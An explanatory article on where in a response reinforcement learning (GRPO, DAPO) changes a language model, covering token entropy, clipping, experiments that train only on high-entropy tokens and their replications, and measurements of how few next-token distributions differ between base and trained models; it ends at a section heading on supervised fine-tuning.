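# Where in a response reinforcement learning changes a language model

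## What does reinforcement learning do to a response, token by token?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores. The model writes a response, an automatic check or a second model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make similar high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use it to make models better at mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks, and to shape how models behave towards users. A response can run to thousands of words, but it normally gets a single score. Even so, several groups of researchers who compared models before and after this training found them nearly the same at most points in a response and clearly different at a few, mostly where the original model was already uncertain. If this is right, it matters for understanding how models acquire dispositions in training and for deciding where to look for them.

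### Tokens and entropy

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the prompt and everything written so far to compute the next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program then draws one token at random, in proportion to these probabilities, and adds it to the text. The temperature setting can flatten the distribution before the draw, for more variety, or sharpen it, for less. Two responses to the same prompt can diverge at any step, and after that their distributions depend on different preceding text.

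How uncertain the model is at a given position has a standard measure, the token entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the model gives "so" and "thus" a probability of 0.5 each. Then H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.693 nats. If it gives them 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the two terms are about 0.010 and 0.046, and H is 0.056 nats. Entropy is near zero wherever one token has almost all the probability. It describes the position rather than the word sampled there, so the same word can appear at a high-entropy position in one sentence and a low-entropy position in the next.

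Language models are nearly certain of most tokens in a chain of reasoning. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, which is roughly the entropy of a choice between two words with 999:1 odds. The fifth with the highest entropy had at least 0.672 nats, about the entropy of a 60:40 choice, so a "high-entropy token" in this literature need not be one the model was very unsure about. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose", which connect one piece of reasoning to the next. Word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas had the lowest average entropy.

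### One training step

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check, for instance a program that compares the model's final answer with the known one. The most common family of algorithms descends from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of complete responses, or rollouts: 64 of them in DeepSeek's experiments. The check gives each rollout *i* a reward Rᵢ, and the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages by comparing each rollout with its siblings:

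Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If four of sixteen rollouts for a question reach the right answer and receive a reward of 1, while the other twelve receive 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct rollout an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one rollout were correct, its advantage would be +3.87. On an easy question with fifteen correct rollouts, each correct one would have an advantage of just +0.26. When all sixteen receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

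The algorithm then changes the model's weights. In the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert writes the basic update, the policy gradient, as the direction that the weights must move to make a token more likely after the text before it, multiplied by a number for how good the outcome was. In GRPO that number is the advantage. A positive advantage raises the token's probability, and a negative one lowers it. The algorithm adds up the weight changes for all tokens in all rollouts.

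The reward scores the whole response, so every token in it gets the same advantage. If a correct rollout has 3,000 tokens, each gets +1.73, whether it belongs to the step that solved the problem, a sentence that restated that step, or a false start that the model later abandoned. In a wrong rollout, the sound steps get the same −0.58 as the mistake. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) notes that a "pivotal deduction" and "stylistic filler" receive the same advantage.

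Tokens with the same advantage do not all change equally, however. Lambert shows that, when the rollouts come from the current model, the expected push at a position equals the covariance between the advantage and the token's gradient. So a token that appears as often in right rollouts as in wrong ones is pushed up about as much as down, and over many rollouts these pushes mostly cancel. We cannot tell from the covariance alone which positions will move, and explaining why uncertain ones should move most takes further argument.

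Some algorithms give each token its own advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network to predict the final reward from each point in the response, and credits a token according to how the prediction compares with what followed. This requires the memory of another large model, and the predictions are hard to get right when only the last token has a reward attached. DeepSeek's researchers also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, so that a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards of the steps that end at or after it. According to *CreditFilter* (2026), though, GRPO-type algorithms have largely displaced those with a second network. Several newer schemes multiply the shared advantage by a non-negative weight for each token, so they can reduce the push on a token in a failed rollout but never reverse it.

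### Clipping, and what DAPO changes

Generating rollouts is slow, so trainers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the rollouts, and large further steps can damage it. GRPO therefore takes over a safeguard from PPO. Let *r* be a token's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the rollout. The algorithm maximises, averaged over tokens,

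min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" replaces any *r* outside the range with the nearest limit, and ε is typically 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become more than 20% likelier than it was, the expression goes flat and the token receives no further push from that batch. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. A token that has drifted the wrong way still receives its full push. (DeepSeek's own run made a single update per batch, so *r* was always 1 and the clip never came into play.) GRPO also subtracts a penalty, the KL term, which grows as the trained model's next-token distributions move away from those of a frozen earlier copy.

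Much of the research on where training acts uses a descendant of GRPO introduced in *DAPO* (2025) by a team at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. This method drops the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning. *DAPO* argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length can end up far from where it began. Dropping it matters for measuring how much training changes a model, because with the penalty in place, a finding that most of the model's distributions had hardly moved would partly reflect the penalty.

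DAPO also raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower one alone. The clip affects tokens unequally, even though every token in a response has the same advantage. With ε at 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 on one batch, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. If an unlikely token hit its limit on every batch, it would need 22 batches to climb from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one. Before the change, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. The model's entropy also collapsed early under plain GRPO, with some groups of rollouts coming out nearly identical, and the higher limit kept entropy up.

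DAPO also discards questions on which all sixteen rollouts succeed or all fail, and samples others until the batch is full. It averages over all the tokens in a group at once, whereas GRPO averages within each rollout first, which gives a token in a long rollout less weight than a token in a short one. Both methods of averaging give equal weight to tokens in the same rollout. With these changes and a gentler treatment of overlong responses, the DAPO team brought Qwen2.5-32B to 50% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 30% using plain GRPO.

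Later variants mostly keep the group comparison but change how clipping works. Lambert describes one of them, CISPO, as a response to the worry that a rare but important token, such as a reasoning step the model at first considers unlikely, can cross the clipping limit and drop out of the update. CISPO keeps such tokens in the update but limits how much they contribute.

### Training by imitation

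In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual alternative, trainers supply finished responses and the algorithm raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it. This needs no rollouts and no check. DeepSeek's researchers fine-tuned a model this way on 776,000 mathematical problems with worked solutions, then applied GRPO to it. Formally, an SFT update is a policy gradient with the advantage fixed at +1 and the supplied responses in place of the model's own.

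The second difference is the larger one here. A supplied solution gives a target token at every position. If it has "hence" where the model would have written "so", SFT pushes the model towards "hence", whether or not the word affects the answer. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote the rollout, and how training changes the probability of "so" depends on how the whole rollout scored. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that SFT therefore drives distributions towards a single token, removing uncertainty where alternatives were useful, while reinforcement learning tends to keep it. They suggest this could explain why models trained by reinforcement learning often cope better with unfamiliar tasks.

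### Three meanings of "where"

A claim that reinforcement learning acts "at a few tokens" can mean three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

This question can be about which tokens receive the training signal. GRPO and DAPO apply it to every token by default. Wang and colleagues blocked the updates from all but the most uncertain 20% of tokens, and their models learned as well as or better than models trained on every token.

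The question can also be about where the output distribution changes. To find out, a researcher feeds the same text to the base model and the trained model and compares their next-token distributions at each position. A position where they clearly differ is called a divergent position. The text must be the same for both because two models writing freely will soon have different text in front of them, which alone would make their distributions differ at almost every position.

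The claim can also concern where a choice alters the outcome, which can be tested without any training. The researcher stops one model partway through a response, generates many continuations from that point, and counts how often each outcome occurs. Repeating this at later points shows where the odds shift. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) uses this method to find "pivotal tokens", at which the probability of solving the problem changes sharply. These tokens are often not errors, but choices that make success less likely. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) applies a similar test at every position to find significant drops, which takes a lot of compute because each position needs its own set of full continuations.

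The positions where training changes a model's token probabilities can easily differ from the positions that determine its answer. Training may teach a model to write "therefore" instead of "so", which changes the probabilities at that position but has no bearing on the answer. The token that settles the answer may also fall at a position where training left the probabilities unchanged.

### Two uses of "forking token"

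Two groups of researchers use the phrase "forking token" for different things, which has added to the confusion. Wang and colleagues use it for a token with high entropy. To support the name, they changed the temperature only at positions with entropy above 0.672 nats. Lowering the temperature there hurt the model's AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere did. Uncertainty at those positions is evidently useful, but the test does not show that each of them changes the direction of the response.

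The other, older use appears in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024), which calls a token forking if replacing it with a plausible alternative leads to a very different outcome. The researchers went through responses from GPT-3.5 token by token, substituted every alternative with a probability of at least 5%, and generated 30 continuations from each. In one response, the most likely final answer was the correct one, the actress Robin Tunney, until the model named Mia Sara in its first step of reasoning. After that token, nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara. Some forks were in less expected places, such as an arithmetic problem where the most likely answer depended on whether an opening parenthesis or the word "by" came next. The group's statistical model detected at least one abrupt shift in 27% of responses to school arithmetic problems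 and 43% of those to general-knowledge exam questions, but in none of those to a simple coin-flip puzzle.

Estimates from thirty continuations are rough, and a true probability of 50% will often come out as 40% or 60%. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two smaller models with 200 continuations per alternative, and 1,000 for two questions. Most of the jitter disappeared. The odds of each answer stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, with sharp changes at a few points. The questions were all multiple-choice and the responses fairly short, so longer responses may show a different pattern.

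High entropy and a large effect on the outcome go together to some extent. At one fork in the GPT-3.5 study, the first digit of a physics answer, the model gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" 29%, which implies an entropy of about 1 nat or more. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) finds that continuations generated from positions where entropy jumps upward vary much more, in both conclusions and wording, than those from positions at the other end of the scale. But an even choice between "so" and "thus" has high entropy and probably doesn't affect the outcome, while a 95:5 choice has an entropy of only 0.2 nats and may decide the outcome when the rare token comes up. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that most tokens that serve to plan the reasoning have high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens serve to plan. This evidence is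 indirect, because planning tokens are defined by their function rather than their measured effect, but it suggests that high entropy also picks out a great many tokens without a large effect on the outcome. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus among researchers on whether high-entropy tokens mark real forks or only uncertainty.

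From here on, "high-entropy token" refers only to the model's uncertainty at a position, and usually means the top 20% of positions by entropy. "Decision point" means a position where resampling (generating many continuations from one point) has shown that the choice of token greatly changes the odds of an outcome. Usage varies elsewhere. For example, *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses "decision points" for any positions above an entropy threshold.

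## Can a model be trained on its uncertain tokens alone?

In June 2025, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba and Tsinghua University reported that reinforcement learning works at least as well when only the most uncertain fifth of a model's tokens contribute to the updates. Much of the later work on where in a response training changes a model starts from this result. Other groups have since rerun the experiment, mostly with much smaller gains or none.

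The idea came from the entropy survey described above, in which 50.64% of Qwen3-8B's tokens were near-certain (entropy below 0.01 nats) and 20% had entropy above 0.672 nats. For the other 29%, one token was favoured but not near-certain. These experiments make the cut at 0.672 nats, so their "low-entropy" group is the bottom 80% of tokens, and more than a third of that group is not near-certain.

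In the temperature test described earlier, lowering the temperature at high-entropy positions did the most harm. Raising it only at those positions gave far better AIME scores than raising it only elsewhere, which could turn the output into nonsense. This is not very surprising, since a flatter distribution in the middle of a word mostly raises the probability of tokens that don't belong there. Both results come from sampling a finished model, so they don't show whether training needs the other 80% of tokens.

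### The masking experiment

Wang and colleagues tested this by changing one thing in DAPO. For each batch, they found the entropy τ that separates the top 20% of tokens from the rest. They then multiplied each token's term in the objective by 1 if its entropy was at least τ and by 0 otherwise, which is called masking. The check still scored the whole response, and every token still had the same advantage, but tokens below τ no longer contributed to the weight updates. The entropies come from the model being trained, so the selected tokens change as the model does.

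The team trained three base models from the Qwen3 family, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Responses could be up to 20,480 tokens long. They tested the trained models on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 responses to each problem.

| Base model | Tokens used in training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Average of six benchmarks (%) | Average response length (tokens) |
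|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | all | 55.83 | 45.63 | 66.59 | 5,849 |
| Qwen3-32B | top 20% | 63.54 | 56.67 | 70.69 | 7,227 |
| Qwen3-14B | all | 45.21 | 38.13 | 61.40 | 4,752 |
| Qwen3-14B | top 20% | 50.42 | 42.92 | 64.39 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-8B | all | 33.33 | 25.42 | 53.71 | 4,022 |
| Qwen3-8B | top 20% | 34.58 | 26.25 | 54.23 | 5,508 |

At 32B, the masked run beat ordinary training by 7.71 points on AIME 2024 and 11.04 on AIME 2025. The gains were about 5 points at 14B and 1 point at 8B, which the team takes as evidence that masking helps larger models more. The 32B gains were smaller on the other benchmarks, ranging from 0.12 points on Minerva to 2.86 on OlympiadBench.

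Each AIME score is based on 16 responses to each of 30 problems, or 480 in total, so 11.04 points means 53 more correct responses. Random variation in the sampled responses gives the difference between two such scores a standard error of at most about 3.2 points. That can't easily explain a gap of 11 points, but it could explain both AIME differences at 8B. The standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, however. Two runs with identical settings can end with different scores, and Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs, so we can't tell how much of the 11 points is due to the mask.

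The 8B model learned about equally well when the team trained it on the 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens with the highest entropy. For the two larger models, 10% was slightly worse than 20%, and using all tokens was clearly worse. When the 8B model trained on only the bottom 80%, its performance fell substantially. The team concluded that high-entropy tokens account for nearly all of the improvement in reasoning, and that the rest contribute little or even hinder it.

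Wang and colleagues suggest that exploration explains the result. Training on the top 20% kept the model's average entropy higher than any other fraction did, so the model may have tried a wider range of solutions. But higher entropy can't be the whole explanation. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding an entropy bonus to GRPO lowered Qwen2.5-32B's average score from 48.56% to 23.32%. Wang and colleagues had argued that such a bonus does harm because it also raises entropy at positions where the model should stay certain.

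Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a more selective test in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, estimating for each token whether its update would raise or lower entropy. When they kept only the updates that raise entropy, it stayed up but the reward was worse. When they kept only the updates that lower it, the reward rose early, but entropy then fell quickly and the model explored less. Training seems to need both kinds of update.

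Wang and colleagues tried twice to go beyond Qwen models and mathematics. First, they tested the 32B models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where the models trained on the most uncertain 10% or 20% of tokens did better than the one trained on all tokens. All of the models had trained only on mathematics, so this tested transfer to programming rather than whether masking works when the training task is programming.

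The other attempt used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which solved only about 1% of the training problems under plain DAPO and often repeated words. The team first fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B, then ran reinforcement learning on the remaining 7,398 problems. The masked run again scored higher, but both runs scored so low on AIME that the team calls the result less convincing than those on Qwen3. The test is also not very independent of the Qwen3 results, because the model had just learned to imitate Qwen.

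### Attempts to repeat the result

Huang and colleagues, most of them at Tencent, ran the largest replication as a baseline for their own method. They trained Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-32B with either one or eight updates per batch of rollouts. Lv, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *GMTS*, trained smaller Qwen2.5 models with the mask, using both DAPO and GRPO. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, trained Qwen3-8B with DAPO. The table gives average scores on mathematics benchmarks. The groups used different benchmarks and settings, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

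| Group | Base model and method | All tokens (%) | Top 20% (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, one update per batch | 57.43 | 57.51 | +0.08 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, eight updates | 56.16 | 55.88 | −0.28 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, one update | 48.56 | 50.73 | +2.17 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, eight updates | 51.48 | 51.49 | +0.01 |
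| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, DAPO | 34.39 | 34.35 | −0.04 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 48.47 | 48.81 | +0.34 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 49.45 | 46.43 | −3.02 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO | 41.06 | 40.01 | −1.05 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO | 38.81 | 39.59 | +0.78 |

The nine differences average about −0.1 points. Training on the top 20% of tokens therefore gives about the same score as training on all tokens, which matches the 8B result but not the gains at 14B and 32B. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), however, reports a gain from the mask in its own experiments.

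For the runs with eight updates per batch, the table compares the mask with GRPO plus DAPO's higher clipping limit, because the mask was designed as an addition to DAPO. At 14B, plain GRPO with eight updates reached 51.13%. The run with the mask scored almost five points higher, and the run with the higher limit but no mask scored slightly higher still, so a comparison with plain GRPO would overstate the mask's effect.

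These replications also have weaknesses. Lv and colleagues used a single random seed. Huang and colleagues report the best score each run reached during training, which favours runs whose scores fluctuate. Repeats are understandably rare, since one of Huang and colleagues' 32B runs took about 16,000 GPU-hours. Li and colleagues did repeat their runs, and the average scores varied by 0.47 points when training on all tokens and by 1.14 when training on the top 20%.

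None of the three groups reran the experiment on Qwen3-32B, the model with the largest gain. They also set shorter response limits. Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues capped responses at 8,192 tokens, and Lv and colleagues capped theirs at 2,048 in the runs shown here. In the original experiment, the 14B and 32B models trained with the mask wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, roughly 2,500 to 5,000 more than the models trained on all tokens. If the mask helps mainly because it leads to longer reasoning, the three groups' runs could hardly have shown the benefit. When Wang and colleagues raised their limit to 29,696 tokens, the masked 32B model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 63.54% to 68.12%, which fits this explanation. But a benefit that comes from longer responses would tell us little about which tokens the model learns from.

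Results outside mathematics are similar. Lv and colleagues trained models of two sizes on programming and on commonsense questions, using both algorithms. Across those eight comparisons, the mask changed scores by between −1.03 and +1.12 points. *EARL* (2025) applies the idea to Verilog, a language for designing computer chips.

The claim that low-entropy tokens contribute almost nothing has less support. When Lv and colleagues used DAPO to train the 1.5B model on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy, its average score rose from 13.03% to 35.81%, compared with 41.06% for all tokens and 40.01% for the top 20%. Training on the bottom 80% therefore gave 81% of the full improvement, and training on the top 20% gave 96%. These shares add up to far more than 100%, so the model could have learned much of the same thing from either group. This is one run of a small model, though, and part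 of the improvement may come simply from learning to give answers in the requested form.

This model did better when trained on the top 50% of tokens than on the top 20% under both algorithms, scoring 41.01% and 40.85%. It did worst with the top 10%.

### A random fifth of the tokens

A model trained on only the most uncertain 20% of its tokens may learn because those tokens are special, or because any 20% would be enough. Li and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on a random 20%. It averaged 33.70%, less than a point below the models trained on all tokens and on the most uncertain 20%. On AIME, where training on only the most uncertain tokens had shown its largest gains in the original experiment, the model trained on a random 20% scored highest, at 8.12%, compared with 5.83% for all tokens and 1.84% for the most uncertain 20%. On the easier MATH benchmark, the model trained on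 the most uncertain 20% scored highest, at 74.41%, compared with 71.80% for all tokens.

There is a statistical reason why a random selection works. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, set it out for a scheme that keeps each token with probability *p* and divides its contribution by *p*. Let *g*ₜ be the push from token *t*, and let *m*ₜ be 1 if the scheme keeps the token and 0 if it doesn't. The update over T tokens is then

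(1/T) Σ (mₜ / p) gₜ

The average value of mₜ is *p*, so mₜ/p averages 1, and the expected update is the same as with all the tokens. With *p* at 0.5, about half the tokens drop out and the rest count double. Sang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way over five runs and matched ordinary GRPO. Dropping tokens does add some noise to the update. Li and colleagues estimate the noise's expected squared size as (1 − p)/(pT) times the average squared size of a single token's gradient. With *p* at 0.2 the factor is 4/T, which is tiny when an update covers hundreds of thousands of tokens.

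The success of a random mask doesn't show which tokens matter, because the model still learns from all of them on average. This holds only if every token has some chance of being selected. An entropy mask never selects tokens below its threshold, so the remaining updates aren't guaranteed to point in a useful direction. Training on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy still works about as well as training on all of them, and this result helps show which tokens matter.

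When Li and colleagues trained only on the 20% of tokens with the lowest entropy, scores stayed near the minimum on most measures and responses shrank to almost nothing. Training only on the first fifth of each response left accuracy near zero, and training only on the last fifth did better but remained far below ordinary training. High-entropy tokens therefore carry a usable signal that the most certain tokens lack, though a random sample carries nearly as much.

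The contents of the top 20% are also less clear than the name "forking tokens" suggests. Huang and colleagues looked at the 1% of positions with the highest entropy in Qwen3-14B at the start of training, and found mostly mathematical terms such as "sqrt" and "times" and formatting marks such as line breaks. Words like "wait" and "perhaps" were common among the tokens the model had sampled at very low probability. The original survey by Wang and colleagues had put such words among the most uncertain, and the disagreement may come partly from the method. That survey ranked words by average entropy, counted only words that occurred more than 100 times, and used the finished Qwen3-8B model instead of a base model.

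Another difficulty is that entropy measures how widely the probability is spread, not how close the decision is. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a position with one clear favourite and a long flat tail can have high entropy. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and a thousand others share the remaining 0.1 equally. The entropy is then 1.02 nats, well above the 0.672 threshold. Several groups have proposed choosing tokens by other measures, including gradient magnitude, KL divergence and shifts in token rank (*Which Tokens Matter?*, 2026).

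### Masked tokens can change too

Masking experiments show which parts of the training signal are enough to produce a given score. They don't show where the trained model differs from its base model, because the model uses the same weights to compute the next-token distribution at every position. Suppose an update makes "however" more likely at one uncertain position. The changed weights also help compute the probabilities at the next position, and the mask doesn't prevent those probabilities from changing. After thousands of updates, the distribution at a position that never contributed to training may have shifted a great deal. Conversely, ordinary training assigns every token an advantage, but many distributions may hardly change.

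The failed run that trained on only the first fifth of each response suggests that such spillover occurs. Responses soon became shorter, even though the token that ends a response is never in the first fifth, so the mask kept it from being trained directly. The update may have spread to later positions, or the changed openings may have led to text that naturally ends earlier. Scores and lengths aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

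Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring the change in a separate analysis, using Qwen3-14B trained with DAPO on all tokens. They had the trained model write responses to the benchmark problems, then computed the entropy at each position under the base model, the trained model and several checkpoints in between. At the end of training, 86.67% of the positions in the trained model's top 20% by entropy were also in the base model's top 20%. Two unrelated selections of that size would share only 20%. Only 2.7% of all positions had therefore moved into the top fifth, and as many had moved out. The overlap was 98.92% after 16 training steps and stayed at about 93% from step 160 to step 800, before falling to about 87% by step 864. The positions that were most uncertain at the start also changed most in entropy on average, mostly upward, while the near-certain ones hardly changed.

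So training largely preserves the pattern of where the model is uncertain. Entropy can miss changes in the model's output, though, because very different distributions can have the same entropy. If the base model gives "so" a probability of 60% and "thus" 40%, and training swaps the two, the entropy is 0.673 nats both before and after. This analysis would count the position as unchanged, even though the most likely word is different. Detecting such changes requires comparing the two models' next-token distributions directly.

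## At how many positions does the trained model differ from its base?

The most detailed comparison of base and trained models' next-token distributions on the same text is *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot team. It found that reinforcement learning left most of these distributions almost unchanged, although the share depended a good deal on the training recipe.

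### A distance between two distributions

The team used the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which builds on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P and Q give a token the probabilities p and q, the KL divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q)

Exchanging P and Q changes the result, and the result is infinite if Q rules out a token that P allows. The JS divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

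JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

It is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.693, when they have no token in common.

The JS divergence is small but above zero for the swap that the entropy analysis could not detect, in which the probabilities of "so" and "thus" go from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6. The average, M, is 0.5 for each word, so D(P‖M) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.109 − 0.089 = 0.020. D(Q‖M) has the same value by symmetry, so the JS divergence is also 0.020. This is below 0.1, the level above which Meng and colleagues call a position highly divergent.

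They also truncated the distributions before comparing them. Their models generated text with top-p set to 0.7, which means the sampler keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.7 and discards the rest. They compared only the remaining tokens because only those could appear in a response. The table shows the comparison with and without truncation for four possible changes to a choice between two words.

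| Base model, "so" : "thus" | Trained model | JS, full distributions | JS after truncation | Does the top choice change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 : 40 | 40 : 60 | 0.020 | 0.020 | yes |
| 55 : 45 | 95 : 5 | 0.119 | 0.189 | no |
| 90 : 10 | 10 : 90 | 0.368 | 0.693 | yes |
| 99 : 1 | 90 : 10 | 0.022 | 0 | no |

Truncation exaggerates some of the larger changes. It also hides any change at positions where both models give the same word a probability of at least 70%, which could have inflated the share of unchanged positions. But when the team repeated the measurement on estimates of the full distributions, the vast majority of positions still had a divergence near zero.

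### DAPO changes more positions than SimpleRL

The main comparison used two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B, one with DAPO and the other with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe that constrains the updates more tightly. Each model wrote 32 responses to every problem of the 2024 AIME, and the team measured how far the model's token distributions diverged from the base model's at each position in those responses. Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. DAPO has no KL penalty, so such a penalty can't explain why most of its distributions barely changed.

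The base model scored 8.2% on this test, SimpleRL 25.5% and DAPO 44.8%. DAPO changed many more positions than SimpleRL but also gained about twice as much, so the comparison can't separate the effect of looser constraints from the effect of having learned more.

The 98% also applies only to text that the SimpleRL model wrote alone. In a later experiment, the team mixed both models' tokens within one response, and positions with a divergence above 0.05 made up at least 8.3% of the average response. The two figures are compatible because mixed text is less typical of either model and this average gives short responses as much weight as long ones. The share therefore depends on the text as well as on the pair of models.

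The team found similar sparsity in Mistral-Small-24B, a model from a different developer, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. But reinforcement learning doesn't always change so few positions. *Rebellious Student* (2026) uses the same 0.1 threshold on responses to 30 hard mathematics prompts. The model trained with GRPO stayed close to the base model at most positions, while the one trained with the paper's own method, which reverses a teacher's signals to encourage exploration, had far more highly divergent positions.

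### The start and end of a response

Average divergence was highest near the beginning of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly near the end. Meng and colleagues link the early peak to choosing a general approach and the late rise to formatting the answer and deciding when to stop. Individual responses varied widely around this average, with large changes scattered throughout.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found much the same pattern with a simpler measure. They compared the most likely next token under Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO, at each position in responses to AIME problems. The base model generated these responses, except that the trained model supplied the token wherever the two models' top choices differed. The top choices differed at 6.0% of positions in the first tenth of a response, 3.1% in the eighth tenth and 3.8% in the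 last. They differed at the first token in all 1,920 responses, where the trained model's top choice was always "Alright" and the base model's was mostly "To" or "Assistant".

Place in the response is still a poor guide to where the models will differ, because even in the first tenth they agreed 94% of the time. In a separate test, Zhang, Lu and colleagues had the base model write the responses alone and marked the 10% of positions with the largest KL divergence between the two models. They then measured how often a randomly chosen marked position ranked above a randomly chosen unmarked one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. It happened 55% to 57% of the time when they ranked positions by place in the response, and about 95% of the time when they ranked them by the base model's entropy.

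### Changes to confident predictions

The 95% figure supports the popular account that reinforcement learning changes a model's predictions only at tokens where the model is uncertain. The SimpleRL results also fit this account, since the base model had been uncertain at most of the highly divergent positions. The DAPO results fit it only in part. Positions that hardly changed were mostly low-entropy, as expected, but the highly divergent positions ranged widely in entropy and included some where the base model had been confident.

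This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that near-certain positions hardly changed in entropy on average. As a made-up example, suppose that 80% of positions are confident, and that training changes 2% of those and 30% of the uncertain ones. Out of 1,000 positions, training would change 16 confident ones and 60 uncertain ones. About a fifth of all the changes would then be to confident predictions, even though training left 98% of confident predictions unchanged.

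The upper clipping limit accounts for at least part of the difference between the recipes. Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO twice, without a KL penalty, once with the usual upper limit of 0.28 and once with 0.2. The run with the lower limit changed fewer positions, mostly ones where the base model had been uncertain, but its largest changes were larger. With the limit at 0.28, a greater share of the highly divergent positions had low entropy in the base model.

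The arithmetic of clipping makes this plausible. Even under the lower limit, a token with probability 0.4 can pass 0.5 in two batches (0.4 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 0.576), while the token in the earlier example, which started at 0.01, needed 22. A higher limit therefore makes the most difference to tokens that start far behind, as all the alternatives do at confident positions.

The claim that training acts only on uncertain tokens is roughly right for tightly constrained recipes but too strong for DAPO. Wang and colleagues used DAPO, with its higher limit, in the masking experiment that did most to popularise the claim.

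### Most new favourites were already near the top

Even at highly divergent positions, the trained model's top token was usually one that the base model also ranked highly. It was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. About 30% of the time, the two models had the same top token, and training had changed its probability, as in the second row of the table above.

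Training rarely made a token the most likely choice if the base model had ranked it far down the list. The trained model's most likely token had a base probability below 0.01 at about 5% of highly divergent positions for DAPO, and at almost none for SimpleRL. Since fewer than 17% of DAPO's positions had changed noticeably, such promotions occurred at fewer than nine positions in a thousand. Meng and colleagues warn that they may still matter for reasoning. A response of several thousand tokens could contain a few dozen, and DAPO, which produced more of them, also performed better.

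The changes also became more uneven during training. The team scored the final model's text with each checkpoint from a DAPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that the largest divergences grew much faster than the typical one. The set of highly divergent positions grew more similar to the final set, slowly at first and then quickly near the end. This is partly expected, because few positions can have passed a fixed threshold early in training.

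### Supervised fine-tuning changes far more

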